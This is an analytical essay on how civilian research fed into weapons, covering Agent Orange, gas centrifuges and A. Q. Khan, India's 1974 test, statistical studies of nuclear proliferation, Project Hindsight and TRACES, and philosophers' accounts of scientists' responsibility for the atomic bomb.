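By the end of the war the Army had stocks of herbicide and equipment for spraying it from aircraft, but had not used them. Britain sprayed 2,4,5-T in Malaya in the early 1950s, and American tests in Vietnam began in August 1961. Spraying in Vietnam used about 73 million litres of herbicide, 63% of it Agent Orange, and covered 15% of South Vietnam's land. The Army had identified both of Agent Orange's ingredients by 1945, so the delay had little to do with science and lasted until an American president agreed to use them in a war.

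Galston helped lead the campaign to stop the spraying. Opponents of the spraying got their best evidence from a study for the National Cancer Institute, which found that 2,4,5-T caused malformations in the offspring of mice and rats. In October 1969 Meselson and two colleagues took the study to President Nixon's science adviser, who telephoned the Pentagon while Meselson was still in his office and agreed on restrictions. The Pentagon cancelled all use of Agent Orange in Vietnam in April 1970, and the last crop-destruction flight took place in January 1971. When Meitner and Rotblat refused weapons work, they withheld only their own labour, which others could replace. Biologists who understood herbicides could do more, because they had evidence that officials lacked.

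### A centrifuge that changed hands

A gas centrifuge separates uranium isotopes by spinning a gaseous uranium compound very fast, so that the heavier U-238 collects nearer the wall. The method started in weapons work. The American bomb programme favoured it at first, and in 1941 it received nearly four times as much money as gaseous diffusion. But the machines kept breaking down, and the programme dropped them in 1944.

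Gernot Zippe, an Austrian physicist, and Max Steenbeck, a German one, solved the main mechanical problems of the centrifuge while they were Soviet prisoners after the war. The Soviet Union was building bombs, so their work was hardly civilian research at that stage. It became civilian in 1956, when the Soviets released Zippe. *Zippe's Centrifuges* (Wellerstein, 2012), drawing on research by the nonproliferation scholar R. Scott Kemp, recounts that Zippe wanted to sell centrifuges commercially and toured Europe and the United States showing people how to make good ones. He spent part of 1958 and 1959 at the University of Virginia, where his progress reports seem to have been unclassified.

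American intelligence had noticed Zippe, and officials soon asked what his centrifuge would mean for the spread of weapons. In February 1960, Union Carbide reported to the Atomic Energy Commission that a small secret enrichment plant "would not be too difficult" to build. It estimated that an industrial country could produce bomb material in about five years, and a country with little industry in about eight if an industrial country helped. Burr (2015), director of the National Security Archive's nuclear documentation project, shows how the United States then persuaded Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands to classify their work. John McCone, the commission's chairman, doubted that secrecy would hold but thought it "worth trying".

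It held for about fifteen years. In the mid-1970s A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, stole centrifuge designs. WISE International, an anti-nuclear campaign group, says they belonged to URENCO, a European consortium that enriches uranium for power stations. Burr adds that the designs alone would not have given Pakistan a bomb, and that Khan's associates also had to buy equipment through secret networks. Khan later admitted supplying Zippe-type centrifuges to at least three countries, according to Electricity Forum's *Slender and Elegant, It Fuels the Bomb*. One customer was Iran, whose nuclear programme Israel and the United States attacked in June 2025, as a report from Harvard's Belfer Center notes.

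Kemp argues that the improvements used engineering ideas mostly from around 1900, so the Manhattan Project could have built a working centrifuge if its designers had developed theirs further. If so, someone else could have done what Zippe did, and engineers in several countries later built their own centrifuges. But Zippe personally saved many people the trouble of rediscovering how to do it, and he went on developing centrifuges for the European nuclear industry.

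### A reactor for peaceful purposes

India got the material for its first bomb from a reactor supplied for civilian research. Canada agreed to supply the reactor in 1956, and it started up in 1960. The United States provided heavy water to moderate it. India promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, but the agreement did not give outside inspectors the right to check.

India built a plant to extract the plutonium that formed in the reactor's fuel, and exploded a nuclear device made with it in May 1974. The government called this a "peaceful nuclear explosion", which would mean it had kept its promise. Canada rejected that description, suspended nuclear cooperation within days and ended it in 1976. The main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which asks for international inspection of what its members sell.

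The reactor stayed where the Canadians had built it, and producing plutonium for a bomb required no change to its physics, so nobody had to steal or copy anything.

### Does civilian nuclear aid lead to weapons programmes?

India's bomb shows that civilian aid can contribute to a weapon. Political scientists have tried to measure how often this happens, but they disagree about the answer.

*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) analysed more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed by pairs of countries between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received peaceful help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to succeed, especially if they faced threats to their security. This held even for help that seemed innocuous, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor. *Correspondence* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010) is a reply in the same journal.

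Civilian nuclear agreements could predict weapons programmes without causing them, because a government that already wants a bomb has an extra reason to ask for civilian help. Rich industrial countries may also be better able both to make such agreements and to pursue weapons.

*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) tested the narrower claim that building nuclear power stations leads to weapons programmes. Its data have 6,198 entries, one for each country in each year from 1954 to 2000. A weapons programme started in 0.17% of the entries for countries with a working power reactor, and in 0.25% of those for countries without one. Counting reactors under construction as well reverses the comparison, to 0.51% for countries with a reactor and 0.20% for countries without.

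These percentages conceal very small numbers. Multiplying them by the country-years they refer to gives

592 × 0.0017 ≈ 1 start with a working reactor, and 5,606 × 0.0025 ≈ 14 without;

780 × 0.0051 ≈ 4 starts with a reactor working or under construction, and 5,418 × 0.0020 ≈ 11 without.

There were about 15 starts in 47 years, and the direction of the comparison depends on about three countries that had begun a reactor but not finished it.

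Miller then ran nine statistical models, some of which adjusted for wealth, industry, alliances and conflicts. In seven, nuclear energy went with a lower chance of a weapons programme. None of the nine effects was distinguishable from zero by the usual standard. The nearest was the broadest measure with no adjustment for wealth or industry, and it depended heavily on Iran, where work on the reactor had stopped by the time the weapons programme began. Without Iran, the p-value rises from 0.09 to 0.26. (The p-value is the chance of seeing an effect at least this large if there were really none.)

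After adjustment for wealth and industry, the same measure gives an odds ratio of 1.4: the odds of starting a weapons programme in a given year are 40% higher with an energy programme. For industrial capacity the ratio is 7.24. If the yearly chance without an energy programme is 0.20%, an odds ratio of 1.4 raises it to about 0.28%. Over 30 years the chance of at least one start would be

1 − 0.9980³⁰ ≈ 5.8% without, and 1 − 0.9972³⁰ ≈ 8.1% with.

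A supplier might reasonably worry about an increase of two percentage points, but there is too little data to show whether it exists. Miller acknowledges that his tests have limited power, but argues that they still count against a large effect because most of the estimates are small and negative.

He also asked whether an energy programme helps a country finish a bomb it has started. Since 1954, four of nine countries with an energy programme succeeded, compared with three of eight without one. North Korea is hard to classify, and he counted it among the countries without one. Moving it to the other group changes the result to five of ten compared with two of seven, which looks like a substantial advantage but depends on one country.

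Fuhrmann and Miller could both be right, because they measured different things. The agreements Fuhrmann studied cover training and research reactors, and more than twenty of the countries that signed agreements about nuclear power never began building a power reactor. Miller deliberately excluded research reactors, but India's plutonium came from one, so his variable does not include the route that alarmed suppliers in 1974.

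Comparing countries also misses technology that crosses borders. Miller fairly counts North Korea as a country without an energy programme, since it had no working power station. But WISE International points out that North Korea got enrichment technology from Khan's network, and that its plant for extracting plutonium followed the design of a Belgian plant that served the nuclear power industry. Other countries' civilian programmes therefore helped North Korea, but a comparison like Miller's would include the effects of that help in its results for countries without civilian programmes.

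The wider literature gives little reason to expect a decisive result. The political scientist Mark Bell re-examined 31 proposed causes of nuclear proliferation and found none that consistently explains or predicts it (discussed in Solingen and Malnight, 2023, *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies*). He also concluded that a weak correlation does not prove a factor has no influence. On present evidence, help with civilian nuclear technology can make a bomb easier to build, but nobody has shown that power stations often lead governments to want one.

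### Hardy's useless mathematics

G. H. Hardy, a pure mathematician at Cambridge, wrote in *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940) that "real mathematics has no effects on war". He gave number theory and relativity as examples and thought it very unlikely that anyone would find a military use for either for many years. He knew that armies used ballistics and aerodynamics, but he found these too ugly and dull to count as real mathematics.

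Relativity was already a bad example, because Meitner had used E = mc² nearly two years earlier to work out the energy of fission. Hardy could not have known that other pure mathematics was in secret military use. In 1932 the Polish mathematician Marian Rejewski had used the theory of permutations to work out the wiring of Germany's Enigma cipher machine.

Number theory found its best-known military use in 1973, in a cipher that lets people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. The recipient picks two prime numbers, say 3 and 11, and publishes their product, 33, along with another number, here 3. To send the message 4, the sender raises it to the power 3 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33:

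4³ = 64, which leaves 31.

The recipient has a private number, 7, and uses it in the same way:

31⁷ leaves 4, the original message.

The 7 works because 3 × 7 = 21 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. An eavesdropper who wants to calculate the 7 has to split 33 into its prime factors, 3 and 11. This is easy for 33, but real systems use primes hundreds of digits long, and their security depends on how hard it is to factor the product.

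Clifford Cocks devised this cipher soon after joining GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, where a colleague told him about the problem. He had studied number theory at university, although the agency had not been looking for expertise in it. GCHQ kept his result secret until 1997. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology independently found the same cipher in 1977 and published it.

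Hardy had died in 1947, so we don't know what he would have thought of the cipher. His own theorems contributed almost nothing to it. It depends on a theorem that Leonhard Euler published in 1763, which mathematicians would have known without Hardy. A cipher is also very different from a nerve agent, since armies use it to protect orders and banks use it to protect payments. Hardy had claimed only that his forecast would hold for "many years", and it did hold for 33 years, at least for number theory.

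### How typical was fission?

The time from a civilian starting point to a military result varied enormously.

| Civilian starting point | Military result | Time between |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery of fission, December 1938 | First atomic test, July 1945 | 6½ years |
| Tabun, December 1936 | Factory production, 1942 | Over 5 years |
| Plant hormones proposed as weedkillers, 1941 | British spraying in Malaya, early 1950s | About 10 years |
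| Zippe's turn to commercial work, 1956 | Khan's theft, mid-1970s | About 20 years |
| Canadian reactor starts in India, 1960 | India's nuclear test, 1974 | 14 years |
| Euler's theorem, 1763 | Cocks's cipher, 1973 | 210 years |

The two shortest times were both achieved by governments arming for a major war or already fighting one. Technical difficulty explains much less, since fission weapons needed new industries, while defoliants needed little more than aircraft with tanks of weedkiller. Fission was unusual because its discoverers' colleagues saw a possible weapon so soon, and in so many countries at once. Schrader also quickly recognised what he had found, but he could tell only his own army.

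Comparing these cases is seriously flawed because people remember them for the military uses that followed. Historians start with a weapon, look for the research behind it and nearly always find some. We can learn very little from this about how likely a given piece of research is to lead to a weapon. Systematic counts of the research behind finished weapons have the same limitation.

These cases can't show how often such research leads to weapons, because that would require a list of all the similar projects that could have led to one, including those that never did. For Schrader, the list would include every insecticide chemist of the 1930s, and for Galston, every botanist who noticed that a chemical damaged leaves. Nobody has such a list, and it would be hard to agree on one. Even for nuclear weapons, where the candidates are countries, Solingen and Malnight note wide disagreement about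 which cases belong in the comparison. The record of successes is incomplete too, because governments hide some of them, as Britain hid Cocks's cipher for 24 years.

Detrick's screening gives a rare partial count. Of about a thousand substances tested by late 1945, the Army judged two, or 0.2%, the most effective. Its researchers presumably chose promising candidates, so the share among all chemicals that affect plants must be far smaller.

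Most countries that acquired nuclear power reactors did not go on to pursue nuclear weapons, although officials and analysts have warned since 1946 that reactors for electricity would spread the bomb. Miller lists 28 countries that built or inherited power reactors and did not pursue weapons between 1945 and 2009. They include Japan, Finland and both Germanys, which all had reason to feel threatened. Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan began energy programmes first and pursued weapons later, which is 5 of 33 countries, or 15%. Seven of the 28 are successor states that inherited their reactors, and without them the share is 5 of 26, or 19%. Even these figures may be too high, because they count Iran and Argentina, and historians dispute whether Argentina ever wanted a bomb.

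Miller suggests that the share of nuclear-power countries that go on to seek weapons is low partly because governments acted on the warnings. Those that feared the spread of weapons attached inspections to reactor sales and watched the buyers closely. A country that relied on imported fuel also had more to lose from sanctions. But CNAS's *Toward a More Proliferated World*, a study by two Washington think tanks, expects sanctions to become less effective as countries find ways round them, so the share could rise even if the reactors stay the same.

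## Measuring the contribution: share of inputs and time gained

Working backwards from finished weapons can show what kinds of research they drew on, but not how often research ends in a weapon. In the 1960s the US Department of Defense did this for twenty weapon systems and found that recent basic research had contributed almost nothing. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of America's basic research, answered with TRACES, a study of civilian inventions. In that study, about 70% of the contributions came from research done with no particular application in mind.

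Both studies measured a share of inputs, meaning the fraction of the pieces of research that went into a product that were of a given kind. Another measure, time gained, is how much later the weapon would have arrived without the work. The two measures often differ because a share of inputs includes all work of that kind that contributed to the weapon, even if the weapon would have arrived just as soon without it.

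### How Project Hindsight counted

The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering's *Project Hindsight* (1969) asked whether the Pentagon's spending on research had paid off. Teams of scientists and engineers studied twenty systems, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, a torpedo, a howitzer, sea mines and a transport aircraft. They identified what was new in each system since its predecessor and asked the designers where each new component or technique had come from. They then put the same question to the people the designers named, and continued until they reached whoever had the original idea. They called each step in the chain an "event", meaning a new idea together with the work that first tested it. The teams had about three months per system and documented 710 events.

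They classed 91% of the 710 events as technology and 9%, about 64 events, as science. In 98% of the science events, the scientist was working on a problem that someone wanted solved for a practical purpose. The figure usually quoted for undirected science, 0.3%, amounts to two events.

Project Hindsight also recorded who had paid. The Department of Defense spent about $10 billion on science and technology between 1945 and 1963, and industry and other government agencies spent about $6 billion. If every dollar had been equally likely to produce something useful for a weapon, the other spenders would have supplied 6/16, or 38%, of the events. They supplied 15%, and 9 of those 15 percentage points came from firms in the defence business. Per billion dollars, that is

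85 / 10 = 8.5% of the events for defence money, and 15 / 6 = 2.5% for the rest.

Research without defence funding contributed to weapons, but at less than a third of the rate of defence-funded research. The comparison is imperfect because the department also paid for some research that had no military aim.

Hindsight's method gave fairly consistent results. Two teams studied the Mark 46 torpedo separately, and one investigated almost 40% more events than the other. The larger sample contained about 90% of the events in the smaller one, and the breakdown by cost, funding and type of laboratory was essentially the same. Because both teams reached similar results by following the same rules, any objection has to be to the rules themselves.

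### What the rules left out

The teams' most important rule was to count only what was new since the predecessor system. If the older system had used a cruder version of a technology, they traced the technology back only as far as that system. They generally ignored anything before 1945, but accepted some scientific events from as early as 1935.

This worked against undirected research in particular. Project Hindsight found that directed basic research took about nine years to reach a weapon, while some undirected research took twenty or more. Fewer than 16% of the technological events used science done since 1935. The rest applied nineteenth-century theory, came from trial and error, or were inventions that needed no scientific explanation. Engineers had learned the older science as students, and no event recorded their use of Newton's or Maxwell's work.

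The office warned readers not to take the findings as a verdict on fundamental research. It doubted that anyone looking for a new source of power would have arrived at the atomic nucleus without the work of Curie, Fermi and others. Recent science had given engineers a fundamentally different way to do something in only two cases: the transistor and related solid-state devices, and the thermal battery.

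Hindsight gave every event equal weight. The office argued that a transistor would have been of little use in a missile's guidance computer if the capacitors and power supply had stayed as bulky as before. Each advance needed the others, it reasoned, so each was worth about the same. But that reasoning undermines the percentages. Minuteman II needed some 50 advances over Minuteman I. If the missile would have failed without any one of them, it is as fair to give each advance all the credit as to give it a fiftieth. Counting events shows how many advances of each kind went into a weapon, but very little about how much any one of them mattered.

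### Would the discovery of fission have counted?

Two of the twenty systems were nuclear warheads, the M-61 and the M-63, but the discovery of fission could not have appeared among their events because they were compared with the older nuclear warheads they replaced, which already used fission. The discovery was recent enough to qualify, since the rule accepted science from 1935 and Hahn and Strassmann did their barium experiment in December 1938. Artificial radioactivity and slow neutrons, both from 1934, would have been a year too early.

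Secrecy would have kept it out anyway, because the team could sample advances only in the non-nuclear parts of the warheads. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering also left both warheads out of some analyses because it had too little data.

The same rules would have given a very different result for the first atomic bomb, since it had no nuclear predecessor. In nearly every system that Hindsight examined, no handful of events explained much of the improvement. The office expected the first fission bomb to be an exception, and thought that "a relatively small number of very significant Events" involving Einstein, Fermi and a few other physicists would account for it. Undirected physics was therefore a large part of what was new in the 1945 bomb. None of that physics was new in a warhead built twenty years later, although the warhead depended on it just as completely.

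### Why TRACES got 70%

TRACES studied new products, such as the contraceptive pill and the video recorder, and followed the origins of each as far back as it could. Critics of Hindsight have usually attributed the difference in results to Hindsight's short time window. TRACES's data allow a rough test of that explanation.

Twenty years before the products appeared, 70% of the non-mission events had already happened, compared with 38% of the mission-oriented ones. Take 100 TRACES events, 70 of them non-mission, and assume that the other 30 all followed the mission-oriented timing. A twenty-year window would keep

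70 × 0.30 = 21 non-mission events and 30 × 0.62 ≈ 19 others.

The non-mission share falls substantially, from 70% to 21/40, or about 53%, but it remains far above 9%, let alone 0.3%. Shortening the window to ten years lowers it only to about 48%. The window can therefore explain only a small part of the gap, so most of the gap must come from the choice of cases and the definitions.

The cases differed in the same way as the first atomic bomb and the M-61. Hindsight mostly compared a weapon with the one it replaced, while TRACES studied the origins of a new kind of product. TRACES also stopped when the product appeared, but Hindsight continued through engineering development, when designers find and solve problems. For the Minuteman II missile, about 60% of the events came after development had started, so a study that stops early will miss a lot of directed work.

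The two studies' definitions also widened the gap between their results. TRACES counted research as mission-oriented only if it developed information for a specific application, and each product's research team made its own judgements. Hindsight counted scientists as mission-oriented if they were working on a recognised problem or within an organised programme. A university physicist on a Navy contract, for example, might measure how ceramics conduct heat because the Navy cares about heat-resistant materials in general. Hindsight would probably have called this work mission-oriented, while TRACES could easily have called it non-mission. To find out how much of the gap comes from definitions, someone would have to classify the same events under both sets of rules.

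Each sponsor's study also reached a conclusion that suited the sponsor. The Pentagon wanted to know how to manage research for results, and the NSF had to defend its budget for basic research. An early version of Hindsight's findings said that recent undirected science had contributed very little. After the NSF and the White House's science office raised concerns, the Pentagon revised this to say that recent science had contributed most when it was oriented toward practical use.

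A 2019 re-examination of both studies defends Hindsight's window for mature weapons. Hindsight's timelines show fewer events more than about five years before development begins, so a longer window might have added little. This argument is reasonable for an improved torpedo, but the decline may partly reflect how the teams worked. They found events by interviewing people, and Project Hindsight says its coverage was better where the people who had done the work were easier to reach. The predecessor rule, as well as the window, kept old ideas out.

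### Later counts

Researchers at the National Defense University later reused Hindsight's approach but defined events more broadly. *Some Recent Sensor-Related Army Critical Technology Events* (Ratches, Chait and Lyons, 2013) counts ideas, models, analyses and management decisions at any stage in a system's life, including concepts that the engineers eventually left out.

Ratches and colleagues trace GPS-guided artillery shells back to the molecular beam work of Isidor Rabi, Fermi's colleague at Columbia, and to Charles Townes's maser and Norman Ramsey's atomic clocks. A study that looked back only twenty years from when the shells entered service would have missed all three men. But Ratches and colleagues chose their events through interviews, in a series of studies that the Army's science office supported to document what its laboratories had done, so their list isn't a sound basis for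 a percentage.

Whitehair and Johnson (2026), in *Evaluating Defense Basic Research Portfolios Through Patent-Paper Linkages*, work in the opposite direction, starting with the research. For a symposium at the Naval Postgraduate School, they took scientific papers from 2010 to 2015 that four American defence agencies had funded, and looked for patents that cited them. They then checked which of those patents belonged to companies that had held a direct contract with the Department of Defense. Their method therefore also covers papers that no patent cited.

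Defence contractors made between 25% and 27.5% of the patent citations for each agency. Adding the four agencies together gives 5,127 of 19,417 citations, or 26%, although some patents may count under more than one agency. Whitehair and Johnson think the steady share is a property of the defence research system as a whole. But it might only mean that companies with defence contracts own about a quarter of the patents in these fields, whoever funds the papers. Comparing this share with the share for papers from civilian agencies would help settle this.

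A contractor's patent also may have nothing to do with weapons, since a company that sells the Pentagon office computers would count in the same way as one that makes missiles. Whitehair and Johnson present the citations as evidence that knowledge spread, not as estimates of what the research caused. Secrecy is another problem with using patents to study weapons. The patent office did not issue Fermi and Szilard's basic American patent on the nuclear reactor until 1955, ten years after Hiroshima.

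### Time gained

None of these counts shows what would have happened without a particular piece of research. For that we need to compare two dates:

time gained = the weapon's date without the work − its date with the work.

The time gained is close to zero if someone else was about to do the same thing. Halban's experiment in Paris to detect neutrons from fission gave a result about eight days before Fermi's in New York. The Paris team therefore brought that knowledge forward by about eight days, and Fermi did not bring it forward at all. If both groups had been working on something else, physicists would have had to wait for another laboratory, perhaps for months. The time two groups gain together can therefore be much larger than the sum of what each gains alone.

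The result is also close to zero if the work was not the bottleneck, the step that sets the date of the final result. If the potatoes need an hour and the fish ten minutes, buying the fish earlier won't get dinner on the table any sooner. Suppose a step could slip by s months before it held anything up, and that without a certain piece of work it would have slipped by d months. Then

time gained = d − s, or zero if d is smaller than s.

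When there are several routes to a weapon, the fastest one determines when the weapon is ready. Nearly all the uranium in the Hiroshima bomb passed through Lawrence's calutrons. But the Army had tested a plutonium device on 16 July 1945, three weeks before Hiroshima, and dropped a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki on 9 August, three days after Hiroshima. If the calutrons had failed completely and the plutonium bomb had kept to its schedule, the first test would have taken place on the same day and the first use in war three days later.

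The two measures also tend to favour different kinds of research. Over 85% of Project Hindsight's technological events happened after a group working on applications had defined the problem. Such research makes up most of the inputs, but it is often replaceable, because a sponsor who needs an answer can ask another laboratory if the first one fails. The discovery of fission had no sponsor who would have noticed a delay and turned to another laboratory.

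### Days apart in January 1939

Once physicists knew about fission, if one of them had not done an experiment, another could have done it very soon after. Frisch detected the large pulses from splitting uranium on 13 January. Badash and colleagues describe how Dunning, Eugene Booth and Francis Slack did the same at Columbia on the night of 25 January, without knowing that Frisch already had. Dunning wrote in his notebook, "Here is real atomic energy!" Frisch's experiment therefore brought the result forward by twelve days at most.

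Bohr and Fermi announced the news at a conference in Washington on 26 January. A group at the Carnegie Institution saw the pulses two days later, after fixing leaks in its accelerator. Physicists at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore saw them the same day. At Berkeley, Luis Alvarez read about fission in the *San Francisco Chronicle* and saw the pulses the next day.

These were mostly checks by people who had heard what to look for. They show that many laboratories had the equipment, but not how soon any of them would have thought of the experiment independently. Alvarez's colleague Oppenheimer at first "proved" to him that fission was impossible. A few hours later Oppenheimer saw the pulses, and within minutes he suggested that fission should also release neutrons.

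Joliot's work is better evidence that Meitner and Frisch's explanation was replaceable. He drew his own conclusions from the German chemists' paper almost four weeks before Meitner and Frisch published theirs. Without Meitner and Frisch, physicists would probably have understood the barium result a few weeks later.

### The years when nobody saw it

The barium result is much harder to judge. Fermi's group first bombarded uranium with neutrons in the spring of 1934 and must have been splitting nuclei from the start. That September the German chemist Ida Noddack criticised their claim to have made a new element, pointing out that Fermi had not ruled out most of the known elements. She suggested that the nucleus might have broken into several large pieces. Her suggestion was correct, but she did no experiment to test it, and no known reaction had broken a nucleus in this way. Physicists and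 chemists ignored her for more than four years.

They had several other chances to discover fission. The Rome group covered its uranium with foil to stop the alpha particles that uranium gives off naturally, but the foil would also have stopped fission fragments. In 1938 Irène Curie and Pavle Savić found that one product of irradiated uranium behaved very much like lanthanum, an element with only 57 protons, but did not conclude that uranium had split. Bohr said "Oh, what fools we have been!" when Frisch told him the explanation.

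Badash and colleagues argue that nobody could have suppressed the news in January 1939, because "scientific ideas occur when their time is ripe" and simultaneous discovery is common. This describes the weeks after the barium paper well, but it doesn't fit the years before it, because the equipment, the uranium and even the hypothesis had been available since 1934. Simultaneous discovery seems to be common when many people are asking the same question, but capable people can spend years asking the wrong one, as they did with fission.

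How long would the discovery have taken without Hahn and Strassmann? A crude estimate treats it as a matter of chance. Suppose the laboratories in Rome, Berlin and Paris were equally likely to find fission, and that together they took 4.5 years. Without Berlin, two-thirds of the effort remains, and the average wait is

4.5 / (2/3) ≈ 6.8 years from any given starting point.

A single discovery is very weak evidence for a rate, and this estimate is almost certainly too long for late 1938. By then Curie and Savić had found a substance that resembled lanthanum, and Alvarez's student Philip Abelson was already studying uranium bombarded with neutrons at Berkeley. A delay of between a few months and two years seems more plausible, but this is a guess. The delay should still be longer than the twelve days between Frisch's experiment and Dunning's.

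### A worked example

How much later would the bomb have arrived if the discovery of fission had come later? The calculation needs three assumptions:

- Physicists needed 31 months to get from the discovery to a convincing case for a bomb. This is the time from December 1938 to the MAUD report of July 1941.
- The American government would not have committed itself to building factories before it entered the war in December 1941.
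- Designing and building the plants, producing the material and making the bomb took another 44 months, to August 1945, and would have taken as long from any starting date.

The case for building a bomb was ready in July 1941, five months before the government was ready to act on it, so fission could have been discovered up to five months later without delaying the bomb. If the discovery had come three months later, the case would have been ready in October 1941 and the bomb would still have arrived in August 1945, 44 months after the government was ready. If it had come a year later, the case would have been ready in July 1942, and the same 44 months would have put the bomb in March 1946. Discovering fission a year earlier therefore brought the bomb forward by 12 − 5 = 7 months.

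The five months are debatable. The physicists' case helped persuade the government, so there may have been no slack. But physicists who started later might have caught up, since the American uranium committee had wasted many months. The table shows the months gained under each view.

| Delay in discovering fission | No slack | 5 months of slack | 12 months of slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 days | 12 days | 0 | 0 |
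| 3 months | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 year | 12 | 7 | 0 |
| 2 years | 24 | 19 | 12 |

Frisch's twelve days shrink to almost nothing whatever we assume about slack. For Hahn and Strassmann, the estimate ranges from zero to two years, mostly because we don't know how soon someone else would have discovered fission.

Under these assumptions, industrial work accounts for 44 of the 80 months between the discovery of fission and Hiroshima. It came last, so it had no slack. Every month that Groves saved by skipping a pilot plant brought the bomb a month closer, provided the month was saved on the fastest route. A better supply of pumps in 1944 could easily have made more difference than an extra nuclear physicist in 1940.

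The model assumes that the American government waits for Pearl Harbor before acting, which is reasonable only if the discovery of fission moves by a year or two. If chemists had taken Noddack seriously and found fission in 1935, the model would still put the American bomb in August 1945. That is hard to believe, because physicists with a convincing case in 1937 or 1938 would have had years to persuade some government to act, and the German army took up Schrader's nerve agent within months in peacetime.

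A delay of even a few months could have mattered a great deal in 1945. A bomb in March 1946 would have come seven months after Japan's surrender, and historians still disagree about how long Japan would have kept fighting without the bomb.

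## What researchers answer for when others build the weapon

Otto Hahn probably affected the date of the bomb more than Frédéric Joliot did, since another group was only days behind Joliot's. But Joliot is harder to excuse, because Szilard wrote to warn him about bombs before he published, and nobody had warned Hahn.

A person answers for an outcome if others can fairly ask them to justify their part in it. Someone with a good justification still answers for the outcome but is not to blame for it. People who defend scientists whose work led to weapons mostly argue that nobody should ask those scientists for a justification.

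### Polanyi's broadcast

In January 1945 the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi appeared with Bertrand Russell on a BBC radio programme, the Brains Trust. Asked what technical uses Einstein's theory of relativity might have, neither could think of any, forty years after Einstein had published it. Within months the first atomic bomb exploded, a practical use of E = mc². In *The Republic of Science*, Polanyi (1962) used the story to argue against steering research towards public benefit. He wrote that science advances by unpredictable steps and that its practical benefits, being incidental to those steps, are "doubly unpredictable". Einstein could not have taken the bomb into account, because it depended on a dozen or more major discoveries that nobody had yet made.

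Polanyi was writing about planning, not blame. Bridgstock, Burch and colleagues (2010), in *Responsibility and the Scientist*, spell out what his claim would imply about responsibility:

1. Scientists answer only for results of their work that they could have foreseen.
2. Nobody can foresee the practical uses of pure research.
3. Pure scientists therefore do not answer for those uses.

This fits Hahn, who was not looking for fission in December 1938, but not Joliot, who had predicted explosive chain reactions in 1935.

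The broadcast is also weaker evidence than it seems. When two eminent men failed to think of a use for relativity, scientists at Los Alamos had already been working on one for well over a year. Badash and colleagues show that others had discussed the possibility in public since the early 1920s. In 1920 the astrophysicist Arthur Eddington wondered whether people would use the energy inside atoms for their well-being or their suicide. The Russian mineralogist Vladimir Vernadsky, with atomic energy in mind, wrote in 1922 that scientists must consider themselves responsible for the consequences of their discoveries. Fermi calculated in 1923 that a gram of matter held more energy than a thousand-horsepower motor would deliver in three years. They foresaw the use long before anyone knew how to release the energy, so their forecasts gave no one a reason to stop a particular experiment.

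The philosopher John Forge partly accepts Polanyi's claim, according to Arribas-Ayllon and Gunnarsdóttir's review of his book *The Responsible Scientist*. He denies that findings are generally unpredictable, since most scientists work within an accepted theory and expect their results to fit it, and patent applicants have to foresee uses. But he agrees that uses can be unpredictable when several lines of research combine into something new. He concludes that scientists can sometimes, but not always, see where their work will lead. In a chapter of the book, *Outcomes of Scientific Research*, Forge (2008) adds that few scientists do work as theoretical as Einstein's. E = mc² is therefore a poor guide to what an ordinary researcher can foresee.

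### Forge's conditions

Forge also rejects the idea that doing pure research exempts scientists from responsibility. He argues that pure and applied research differ in their aims and settings, not in their content. A clockmaker uses the same relation between a pendulum's length and its swing that Galileo studied. Fermi's reactor of 1942 was a step towards making plutonium, the beginning of nuclear power and a confirmation of nuclear theory. It counts as applied research because of the project it belonged to. Forge says that at another time Fermi would have published the work in a journal first.

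On what Forge calls the standard view, people answer only for what they intend. He widens this to include what they foresee, because someone who knowingly goes ahead has shown a preference for doing so over stopping. He then adds some outcomes they did not foresee but were in a position to know about. Scientists know that research affects people outside the laboratory, so they can't excuse themselves by saying that they never thought about it. Roughly, then, scientists answer for an outcome if

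- their work contributed to it,
- they had control over whether to do that work, and
- they intended the outcome, foresaw it or were in a position to foresee it.

In December 1938 Hahn did not meet the third condition. Physicists could calculate from nuclear masses that splitting a heavy nucleus would release energy, but they had no good reason to think that one could split. Hahn lost this excuse in June 1939, when Siegfried Flügge, a physicist at his institute, published a calculation that a chain reaction could consume a large mass of uranium in less than a ten-thousandth of a second. Flügge expected "an exceedingly violent explosion". Hahn could therefore plead ignorance about the discovery, but not about his wartime research for a project that interested the army.

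Hahn judged himself more harshly. According to a British officer's report printed in Physics Today (1995), Hahn "felt personally responsible for the deaths of hundreds of thousands" when the officer told him about Hiroshima at Farm Hall. He was right that his discovery had made the bomb possible, but under Forge's conditions that is not enough to make him answerable for it.

Joliot's case is less clear, because the conditions don't specify how closely the outcome has to match what he foresaw. Szilard warned him about a bomb in the hands of "certain governments", which in 1939 plainly included Germany's. Germany never built one, but the United States built the bombs that killed people, and some of the refugees who had asked Joliot to keep quiet helped start the American project.

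If knowing that some government might build a bomb was enough to make Joliot answerable for publishing, he owed a justification. He had a reasonable one in March 1939, when he had received a warning but no request to wait. It was weaker in April, after he had exchanged cables with Szilard's friends, who asked him to delay and told him that others would cooperate.

Forge's example from the years before the Manhattan Project is Rudolf Peierls. In June 1939 Peierls hesitated to publish his formula for the critical mass. In a later explanation reported by Badash's group of historians, he said he did not want to draw attention to "something as delicate as that". He published the formula once he was convinced that a chain reaction in ordinary uranium was very unlikely and that nobody would separate enough U-235. Less than a year later, he and Frisch concluded that a bomb was possible. Peierls had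 asked the question Forge wants scientists to ask, and got the answer wrong. Whether he did what he should have done depends on how much the test demands of scientists. If they only have to make a serious attempt to foresee harm, he met that requirement.

Arribas-Ayllon and Gunnarsdóttir object that Forge judges individuals without considering the rivalry, institutional pressure and hidden information around them. All three affected Joliot, who needed results to raise money and did not know that Fermi had agreed to wait. These facts help to justify his decision, but they don't show that it needed no justification.

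### Why so few physicists asked in 1939

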